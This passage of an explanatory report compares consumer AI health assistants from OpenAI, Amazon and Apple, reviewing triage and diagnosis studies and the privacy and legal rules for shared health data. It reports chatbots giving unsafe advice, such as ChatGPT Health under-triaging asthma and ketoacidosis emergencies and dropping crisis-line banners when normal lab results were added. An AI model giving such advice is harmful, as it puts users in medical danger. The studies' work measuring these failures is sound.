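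Specialised care can cost more. In September, One Medical's weight management programme, which covers 48 states and Washington, D.C., charged $39 for a message consultation and $59 for a video visit (Pennic, 2026, *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States*). The five free consultations were still available at the end of October (PYMNTS, 2026, *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can't*). It is unclear whether Amazon's gradual rollout has reached all US customers.

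Neither company's usage figures show how many people have connected their records. In January, OpenAI counted about 230 million people asking about their health each week and more than 40 million each day. By a rough estimate, the average person who asked did so on a little over one day a week.

According to Amazon figures reported by PYMNTS, virtual visits nearly tripled year over year in the first quarter, and most now start in Health AI. But Amazon opened the assistant to non-members only three weeks before that quarter ended, so the wider release can explain little of the increase. Some patients who now start in Health AI would have booked a visit anyway.

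### One cholesterol result in three apps

The following example uses an invented patient to illustrate functions that the companies have documented. The apps' real answers could differ.

A 50-year-old American woman's blood test shows an LDL cholesterol level of 165 milligrams per decilitre, up from 130 two years ago. LDL is the type of cholesterol that builds up in arteries. Doctors base treatment on both the LDL level and the patient's overall risk of heart disease, which depends on factors such as age, blood pressure, smoking and family history.

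Three other facts matter. A second clinic once diagnosed her with an underactive thyroid, which can raise cholesterol. Her father had a heart attack at 50. She recently bought red yeast rice on Amazon, a supplement that can contain the same substance as a prescription statin, the usual type of cholesterol drug. Taking it with a statin would increase the risk of side effects. She asks each app why her cholesterol has gone up and what she should do. The table shows how each app could learn the relevant facts.

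| Fact | ChatGPT Health | Amazon Health AI | Apple study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her two LDL results | She connects her usual clinic | Her clinic shares them through an exchange | They are in HealthKit and she shares them |
| Thyroid diagnosis | She connects the second clinic or adds the condition herself | The second clinic shares it through an exchange | She probably has to mention it |
| Father's heart attack | She adds it to her family history | It is in a doctor's notes, or she mentions it | She has to mention it |
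| Red yeast rice | She has to mention it | It may appear among her health purchases | She has to mention it |
| Less walking this year | She connects Apple Health | She has to mention it | She shares her activity data |

In ChatGPT, she could tap the new result to see an explanation and a chart of the rise without typing anything. If she then asked about the cause, ChatGPT could connect the thyroid diagnosis with the higher cholesterol and suggest asking her doctor for a thyroid test. It could also write a short list of questions that mentions her father's heart attack. She would have to make the appointment herself. If her doctor repeated the test, the new result could sync to ChatGPT and prompt an update.

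Amazon's sample questions include a request to explain recent cholesterol results. After explaining hers, Health AI could offer a visit with a One Medical clinician, who could order a thyroid test or prescribe a statin if she needed one. The free Prime consultations might not cover this visit, because high cholesterol isn't among the conditions Amazon names as examples. If she started taking a statin, Health AI could later send the renewal requests. She should still tell the clinician about the red yeast rice, because Amazon says the assistant can use her purchases but doesn't say they appear in the summary the clinician receives.

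The Apple study app would answer from medical literature and link to its sources, as Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026) also described. This could help even without her records, because a good general answer about raised LDL would mention thyroid disease as a possible cause, and she might recognise her own diagnosis. If she shared her lab results, the app could tailor the answer to them and help her prepare for an appointment, according to Technopolis News. It might also suggest that she contact a provider, although Apple hasn't said whether a result like hers would trigger that suggestion. She could then rate the answer. Apple could see whether her cholesterol later fell only if she had another test and shared the result.

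## How well people do with health chatbots

Apple says it wants to learn whether people understand AI health answers and what they do next. A University of Oxford trial suggests that people have trouble using such answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a chatbot did better than those using one.

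### The Oxford trial

The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February, enrolled 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited them through an online panel, paid them £2.25 each and made each group resemble the national population. Participants read up to two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

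Participants then chose the care they needed on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of these counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

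The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all groups, about 43% of answers about the level of care were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

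Command R+ grounds its answers by searching the internet first, but its users in the Oxford study did no better than the others at naming conditions. Apple's study uses more selective grounding, in medical journals, but the Oxford result suggests that better sources may not be enough.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations to see whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

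| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models received the full scenario when tested alone, but participants described it to them in their own words and left out some of the information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

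Even more information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

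The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models in this study are now old, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, well before any of the three companies' 2026 launches. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that an earlier study, apparently this one, had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in the Oxford study could already name a relevant condition nearly every time. A newer model would help most if it asked better questions and made its main point harder to miss.

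The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A person with a headache knows more about it than someone who has just read a paragraph describing one, but may also be frightened and in pain.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. They ran the test from 9 to 11 January, days after OpenAI announced the product, when it used a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. The researchers typed in the cases themselves, so the test measured ChatGPT's advice, not how patients would interpret it.

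The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles to care, or adding a comment from a friend or relative about the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. The options were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely.

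In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the condition needed, each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 65% of its answers about non-urgent problems, usually by suggesting a routine appointment, but it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general, because it comes from only two conditions. These were an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an asthma case, ChatGPT identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis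 and a tear in the aorta, it never under-triaged.

Adding test results and other findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by preventing unnecessary appointments, but it didn't clearly reduce under-triage in the emergencies. The under-triage rate was 47% without the findings and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for all three companies because they encourage users to share their data. A normal or only slightly abnormal result can make a model too confident that nothing is wrong.

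The most worrying result concerned suicide. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the symptoms and history of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 answers included a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared in none of the 16 answers when they added normal lab results, which had no bearing on the risk.

### Whether the test was fair

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the Mount Sinai test, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that its design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some merit. The prompt required ChatGPT to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, which are rules a worried person texting about asthma wouldn't set.

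In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the rules mattered. They gave the 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

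| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The models appeared less safe when they answered in prose, which is how people use them. But with the patient-style wording, every prose answer that was counted as under-triage included advice to see a doctor soon, and many included conditional instructions. For ketoacidosis without lab results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two AI judges had to reduce this to one of the four lettered options, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours".

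In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers. The original asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format. However, a physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that this patient needed to go to an emergency department, so some of the measured error is disagreement between doctors.

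This makes the 52% figure unreliable, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe or explain the missing crisis banners, which are separate from the urgency rating. A conditional answer also works only if the reader follows the conditions. The Oxford participants often left even the name of a medical condition mentioned in the chat out of their final answer, so some people would probably remember "see a doctor today" and forget the part about the ketones.

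*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots, including a later ChatGPT model, on patients' questions about breathing problems. It reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 of 150 answers (4.7%). Among the high-risk cases, it under-triaged 4 of 50, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's result is far better than the asthma result from January, but the questions were different, so the two rates don't measure how much it improved. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-5.5 as well.

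### How OpenAI grades its models

OpenAI's main evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that it built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. Doctors wrote a scoring checklist for each conversation. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for harmful content.

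A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum available. Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for using plain language, but deducts 8 for suggesting that they wait. A plainly worded reply that recommends an ambulance but doesn't ask about breathlessness gets 15 out of 20, or 0.75. If it also suggests waiting, it gets 7 out of 20, or 0.35. OpenAI averages the scores across the conversations.

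Another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against the rubric. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as often as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This makes it cheap to grade thousands of replies, but GPT-4.1 may miss some of the same problems as the OpenAI models it grades.

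Longer replies tend to satisfy more criteria, so OpenAI also reports scores adjusted for length. On LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which recorded results in late June, a preview version of GPT-5.6 had the highest adjusted score, 57.0 out of 100. A safe answer can lose points for leaving out a useful question, and an answer with one dangerous sentence can keep many of its points, so the score isn't the percentage of answers that were correct.

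HealthBench Professional is a newer and harder test of clinical tasks. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that in about a third of its examples, physicians tried to make models fail. They also collected answers from physicians in the relevant specialty, with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for health professionals, outscored these physicians and the ordinary GPT-5.4. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 59 for the clinicians' version and 48.1 for the ordinary one. By May, a system called MDIA had reached 62.7.

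The score of 59 is for a product that patients can't use, and the gap of about 11 points shows how much the tools and instructions around a model can matter. When OpenAI launched the consumer health feature in July, it said every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, but it gave no scores in the announcement.

Both benchmarks end with the model's reply, so they can give credit for a clear warning but can't measure whether anyone noticed it. The Oxford researchers found that their participants' results were largely unrelated to the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. HealthBench is more realistic than a medical exam, and its scores may predict users' results better, but that needs testing with users.

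### Amazon's artificial conversations

MedCity News reported that Amazon trained and tested Health AI on hundreds of thousands of software-generated conversations based on One Medical's primary care data. According to Fierce Healthcare, the conversations covered clinical safety, emergency response and compliance.

With so many conversations, Amazon can look for rare failures that a trial of 1,000 people would probably miss. If an assistant mishandles one emergency in 5,000, a test with 100,000 emergencies should produce about 20 failures for engineers to study. No company could responsibly run a test like that on people having real emergencies, such as heart attacks.

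Tests with simulated patients may overestimate how well real people would do. The Oxford team repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The team told the simulated patients to use everyday language and gave them no medical knowledge, but they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult, and its results for naming conditions had no relationship to those of the real participants.

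Amazon may have built more realistic simulated patients than the Oxford team. It has One Medical's data to work from, and it could make some patients vague, mistaken or impatient. But if the same software produced both the training and the test conversations, Health AI may have learned patterns specific to that software, and its test results would look better than its performance with customers.

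Amazon requires Health AI to at least match clinicians, but how demanding that is depends on the conditions the clinicians worked under. A clinician who reads only a chat transcript can't see that the patient is pale or hear them struggling to breathe, so matching that clinician is easier than matching one in the room. The requirement also doesn't cover what patients do with the advice. Health AI may correctly recommend an urgent visit that the patient never books, although Amazon should at least be able to see whether someone books through One Medical.

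### OpenEvidence and doctors' questions

Tests of OpenEvidence, the company that answers the questions in Apple's study, have mostly used medical questions from doctors or researchers. Their results conflict.

In June, New York University researchers published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, with general models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and Gemini 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic health conversations, OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and GPT 88.0%, though the conversations came from OpenAI's HealthBench, which may have given GPT an advantage. The general models also did better on 100 real questions from physicians. Two outside experts told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that this comparison was among the most convincing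 parts of the study.

OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Even if the accusation is true, it would not by itself make the scores wrong.

iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a comparison by another medical AI vendor, describes a later preprint in which 149 physicians graded answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. They rated OpenEvidence higher for accuracy, usefulness and the quality of its sources. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who presumably ask it the kinds of things it does well.

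Smaller studies also had mixed results. In *Battle of the Bots*, a test of 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence was one of the two best. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence did best when clear guidelines existed and that its accuracy varied in complex cases.

OpenEvidence's citations appear to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references in its answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They didn't check whether the cited papers supported the claims.

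### Newer trials with real users

Google has run two large studies in which people asked AI about their own health. Both suggest that a chatbot works better when it leads the conversation.

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and they were about 28% more accurate on average. A list counted as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the participant later reported from a health professional.

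Physicians who read the same conversations made less accurate lists than the AI did, but they couldn't ask their own questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered.

Interviewing the user could therefore recover much of what the Oxford participants left out. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant got better at asking for relevant context, which would help for the same reason. But Breda and colleagues measured the assistant's list of diagnoses, not what people understood or decided, so their study can't show whether users still missed the correct diagnosis in the end.

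Google's other study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), was closer to Apple's interest in helping people prepare for appointments. It compared an assistant that guided people through the preparation with a plainer chatbot. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The guided assistant asked about the reason for the visit, explained what might happen, and helped the user write a list of questions for the doctor.

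After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plainer one. In the guided group, 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% in the other group. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated the guided preparation as comprehensive more often (67.2% against 50.6%) and found both versions similarly safe.

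This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can help people, even when the underlying model stays the same. It doesn't show that either chatbot was better than going without AI, because everyone in the study used AI. Google randomised 5,960 people, but the analysis covers only 802 of them because the rest dropped out or didn't qualify. Those 802 people held 866 conversations, of which 460 led to an immediate survey response and 95 to a response two weeks later.

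Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the users' ratings and the clinicians'. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a much smaller study. Its ten lay raters liked every model's answers about equally, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality. For ChatGPT, lay raters found answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten people are far too few to establish that accuracy and clarity conflict, but it is plausible, since the qualifications that make a medical answer accurate also make it longer and more difficult.

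### What is left for Apple's study to find out

That conflict makes Apple's rewording of OpenEvidence's answers worth studying. If the plain versions are easier to understand and keep the important warnings, Apple will have solved a problem that grounding alone doesn't address.

Apple can also observe how people use a current system for their own symptoms over many months, which the Oxford trial couldn't. They may get better at it. Someone who starts by asking "Why am I tired?" might learn to mention a new medicine or a recent illness. Or they may grow careless and stop opening the citations after the first week. The SymptomAI results suggest that participants will often leave out information the app needs if it doesn't ask follow-up questions. HealthKit data will fill only some of the gaps, since it can supply a resting heart rate but not that the chest pain started on the stairs.

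Given the missing crisis banners, Apple could test the app before looking at any participant's results. It could send the same alarming messages with and without a week of normal heart rate and sleep readings. If the warnings disappear when the normal readings are included, sharing more data would make the app less safe for the people who most need a warning.

The Oxford trial is the only study of lay users described here that compared people using a chatbot with people who had none, and its models date from 2024. The most important question is still whether people now make better decisions with a health chatbot than with a search engine. Apple could answer it only with a comparison group.

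## What happens to the health data

People who share lab results, prescriptions and sleep records with an AI assistant can get more personal answers. Apple promises not to train AI models on data from its study, and OpenAI makes a similar promise about the health data people connect to ChatGPT. Amazon trains its models on patterns from patients' conversations, but it is the only one of the three that says it handles the data under HIPAA.

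### What leaves the iPhone in Apple's study

According to Inquisitr, Apple said that the iPhone removes identifying details from a participant's question before it goes to OpenEvidence, and that OpenEvidence deletes the question and answer within 24 hours. Apple left both points out of its press release, but did promise there that study data "will not be used to train AI models".

Removing names and phone numbers doesn't always make a question anonymous. Someone might write that they coach the swimming team at a particular school and have just tested positive for hepatitis C. The software would have to detect that the job and the school together identify one person.

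Apple hasn't said whose software combines HealthKit data with the literature, so it is also unclear whether OpenEvidence receives measurements such as a participant's resting heart rate.

### What Apple keeps

The 24-hour limit applies to OpenEvidence. Apple has to keep data much longer because its study lasts over a year. Besides the questions, ratings and surveys, Apple collects participants' age and education at enrolment and any comments they write on the answers.

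The consent form that people see during enrolment sets the exact rules for their health data. The closest public document is the *Apple Health Study Apps Privacy Policy* (Apple, 2020), which covers all of Apple's health research apps. It is six years older than the chatbot study, and the consent form overrides it if the two conflict.

Under that policy, a random code replaces each participant's contact details before the data reaches Apple's systems. Other members of the study team, such as the lead investigator, may keep the data in identifiable form, so the coded data isn't anonymous. Apple may also disclose data to regulators, to police with a valid legal order and, if the consent form allows it, to approved outside researchers.

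The study's App Store label indicates that the app may collect identifiers and link them to the user's identity, according to a Unite.AI report cited by Inquisitr. The label covers everything the app collects, while the promise to remove identifying details applies to what OpenEvidence receives, so both can be true. Apple's *Health Fitness Apps Privacy* (2025) explains that developers fill in these labels themselves, and Apple is both the developer of this app and the owner of the store.

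Apple's promise not to train models doesn't rule out other uses of the data. The 2020 policy allows Apple to use coded data "to develop health-related products". For example, if participants kept misreading answers about blood pressure, Apple could rewrite its instructions to the model without training anything. Apple's *Consumer Health Personal Data Privacy Policy* limits the company's use of study data to the purposes in the consent form, so participants can check whether that form lists product development.

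When a participant withdraws from the study, Apple stops collecting new data, but under the 2020 policy it may keep and use what it already has. Researchers have a good reason to keep this data, because deleting the data of everyone who left would worsen the bias that dropout causes. Deleting the app doesn't withdraw a participant from the study.

### How OpenAI changed its separation of health data

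In January, OpenAI protected health data by keeping it in a separate space within ChatGPT. The space had its own storage and its own memory, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user for later chats. ChatGPT could use context from other chats in the space, such as a recent move, but OpenAI promised that health information would "never flow back". It didn't train its foundation models on conversations in the space. On a help page for that version, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI added that it didn't use the information for advertising or show ads in the space.

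In July, OpenAI made connected data available in all conversations. Since then, if ChatGPT uses that data in a conversation, OpenAI doesn't train its foundation models on the conversation or use it to target ads, whatever the user's settings. Otherwise, the user's ordinary training setting applies.

OpenAI's new rules give more protection to users who have given it more data. If ChatGPT reads a positive HIV test from a connected record, OpenAI excludes the conversation from training, but if the user types the result into a chat, OpenAI may train on it unless the user has switched training off. In January, a user could have avoided this by asking in the health space, without connecting anything.

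OpenAI's advertising promise became narrower too. In the July announcement, the company promised not to use connected data to target ads, but it didn't repeat its promise to show no ads in the health area.

Apple's rules also protect data from an iPhone. Apps that use HealthKit may not use the data for advertising or disclose it for that purpose, according to Apple's *Encrypted data*. The data goes directly from HealthKit to the app without crossing Apple's network. When a user connects a hospital to ChatGPT, the records don't come from HealthKit, so the user relies on OpenAI's promise alone. Those records probably also pass through b.well, OpenAI's records partner.

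ChatGPT can also send health information to other services. For example, a user might ask it to share a training plan that draws on Apple Health data with a running partner. OpenAI says extra safeguards check that the sharing matches the request, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm. OpenAI tests these safeguards with red-team exercises, in which testers try to make the system fail.

A user can disconnect a hospital or Apple Health at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already written about the data stays in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from medical records, but it can create them from a conversation about a record, so someone who wants to remove everything also has to check the saved memories.

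Courts can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted several months.

### What Amazon means by "abstracted patterns"

Two Amazon health executives, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, wrote that the company trains Health AI on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". In their example, many patients ask about medication interactions, and Amazon uses the patterns, without patients' names, to improve its answers to similar questions.

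Amazon could do this in at least two ways. It could notice that thousands of patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug, then create new practice conversations on that subject, which would reveal almost nothing about any one patient. Or it could remove the names from real conversations and train on the rest. That could leave a rare diagnosis, a job and a family history in the training data, and language models sometimes memorise unusual passages and repeat them. The word "abstracted" suggests the first method, but the executives' description doesn't exclude the second.

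Under HIPAA, health data counts as de-identified only if a company removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, or has an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to data that meets this standard. Amazon's phrase "directly identifying information" could describe a weaker standard.

If the data isn't fully de-identified, Amazon needs another legal basis for training on it. HIPAA lets providers use patient information for "health care operations", such as quality improvement, without asking each patient. Improving Health AI's answers might qualify, though the rules don't mention AI training. Amazon says it uses protected health information, HIPAA's term for identifiable patient data, only in ways that HIPAA permits. In its January announcement, Amazon doesn't describe a way for patients to opt out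 of the training.

Amazon says its ads business doesn't use protected health information from One Medical or Amazon Pharmacy, and its store doesn't use that information to market "general merchandise". So a conversation about arthritis shouldn't lead to ads for easy-grip garden tools. It is less clear whether Amazon could use the conversation to promote its own health services. Amazon also says it doesn't sell customers' personal data.

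The table compares the companies' stated rules. Apple's entries on advertising and leaving the study come from the 2020 policy, which the consent form may change.

| | Apple study | ChatGPT Health | Amazon Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Apple and the study team; OpenEvidence gets questions without identifying details | OpenAI, and probably b.well for medical records | Amazon and One Medical |
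| Model training | None on study data | None of the foundation models on connected data or chats that use it; other chats follow the user's setting | On "abstracted patterns" from conversations |
| Advertising | Not among the listed uses | No targeting with connected data | No use by Amazon Ads or to market general merchandise |
| When the user leaves | Apple stops collecting but may keep earlier data | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; chats stay until the user deletes them | Amazon gives no deletion period in its January announcement |

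### Why HIPAA covers One Medical but not ChatGPT

HIPAA applies to health care providers that bill electronically. One Medical treats patients and bills their insurers, so the law covers it. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to consumers, it isn't working as a contractor for their hospitals, so the law doesn't cover that service, just as it generally doesn't cover consumer health apps, according to Fortune.

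The woman with the LDL result of 165 has a right under HIPAA to a copy of it, which she can send to ChatGPT. HIPAA still requires her clinic to protect the result, but the law doesn't apply to OpenAI's copy. It probably wouldn't apply to a copy she shared with the Apple study either. If One Medical fetched the result for Amazon's Health AI, HIPAA would protect that copy.

A company can follow HIPAA's security rules without being subject to the law. Apple says its older Research app stores data in a system designed to meet HIPAA's technical safeguards, such as access controls. These safeguards help protect the data, but they don't give participants the legal rights that One Medical's patients have.

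HIPAA lets patients see their records and ask for corrections, but it gives them no right to have records deleted, and state laws generally require providers to keep them for years. An OpenAI user may find it easier to delete a lab result than a One Medical patient would. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which can investigate and impose fines.

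### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Breaking a privacy promise can be deceptive even if the promise was voluntary. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health data with Facebook and other advertising platforms despite promising to keep it private. If OpenAI targeted ads using connected medical records, or Apple trained a model on study data, the FTC could bring a similar case.

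The FTC also polices companies' changes to earlier privacy promises. In 2004, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of changing its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. OpenAI's early users connected their records when it promised that health information would never flow into other chats. In July, OpenAI's default was to ask for permission before using the data more widely, which reduces the legal risk. The looser default it introduced by the end of November would be harder to defend if it applied to those early users without a new choice.

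A separate FTC regulation, the Health Breach Notification Rule, covers personal health records that HIPAA doesn't. These are electronic records that can draw information from several sources and are managed for the individual. ChatGPT's health feature probably fits this definition, since it combines hospital records with phone data for the user's benefit. Apple's research database fits less well because Apple keeps it mainly for the study.

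Under the rule, a company has to notify affected users within 60 days of discovering a breach, which can be a hack or the company's own unauthorised disclosure. GoodRx, a drug discount company, paid $1.5 million in 2023 in the first case under the rule, after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers. The FTC can seek penalties for breaking the rule, but it generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception alone, and consumers can't sue under either law.

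### What Washington State adds

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects some consumer health data that HIPAA doesn't. It applies to state residents and to people whose data a company collects in the state. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what it needs for the service a person requested, and separate consent to share it. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation.

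The act gives people the right to have their data deleted and to get a list of everyone the company shared it with. The company must pass deletion requests on to those recipients. A ChatGPT user in Seattle has these rights by law, so OpenAI can't withdraw them by changing a help page.

The law's definition of health data includes conclusions that a company draws from other information. If Amazon inferred that a customer had hypertension because they bought a blood pressure monitor, that inference could count as health data. The law exempts information that HIPAA protects, so it would mostly not cover Health AI conversations held by One Medical.

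Washington's attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals can sue through the state's consumer protection law. They must show an injury to their business or property, which may be difficult for someone whose only loss is privacy. Nevada has a similar law, but it doesn't let individuals sue. California's medical confidentiality law can treat a company that offers software for managing medical information as a health care provider, so ChatGPT's health feature might fall under stricter rules there.

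Washington's act also exempts some research, and the Apple study could qualify. One exemption covers research that follows federal rules for protecting human participants. Another covers public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, if an institutional review board or similar independent body approves and monitors it and determines that the company has reasonable safeguards against privacy risks, including re-identification.

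Apple would have a plausible case. It plans to make the findings broadly available, according to Inquisitr, and its 2020 policy mentions an independent review board for its studies. But Apple hasn't named a board for this study in its announcement, and a court might ask how much research that also guides Apple's products serves the public interest.

The exemption would matter most to people who leave the study. If it applies, a participant in Washington couldn't use the act to make Apple delete data it had already collected. They could still demand under state law that OpenAI delete the same heart rate data if they had connected it to ChatGPT.

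### Whether the study protects people better

Apple's study has privacy advantages. OpenEvidence reportedly receives questions without identifying details and keeps them for a day at most. The study's ban on AI training covers all study data, including questions from people who share nothing from HealthKit, while OpenAI's covers only conversations that use connected data. Participants also agree to the stated purposes for their data before they start.

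Apple wants to know how much education participants have, whether they trusted an answer and what they did next. An ordinary chatbot company usually doesn't learn these things, since a ChatGPT user can ask about chest pain without mentioning any of them. Apple can also link the replies to months of sleep and heart rate data from the same person. The combined record would reveal more than any of its parts, and replacing the person's name with a code wouldn't make it less revealing.

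How much data a participant gives Apple depends largely on their choices. Someone who declines the surveys and shares no HealthKit data gives little more than their questions, some demographic details and a record of how they use the app. That is probably less sensitive than the data of a ChatGPT user who connects their records from three hospitals. A participant who shares everything may give Apple a fuller picture of their daily life than either competitor has, and have a weaker right to get that data back.

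Researchers can apply to the National Institutes of Health for a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally lets them refuse to hand over identifiable data in court. Apple doesn't mention one in its announcement. A certificate would give participants a protection that ChatGPT users don't have, which would matter to anyone asking about drug use or an abortion.

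## Medical-device and research rules

None of the three companies describes its assistant as a medical device, but they don't decide alone whether it is one. US law treats software, including research apps, as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Device makers generally have to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), follow quality rules and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Many devices also need the FDA's permission before they go on sale.

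### How software becomes a medical device

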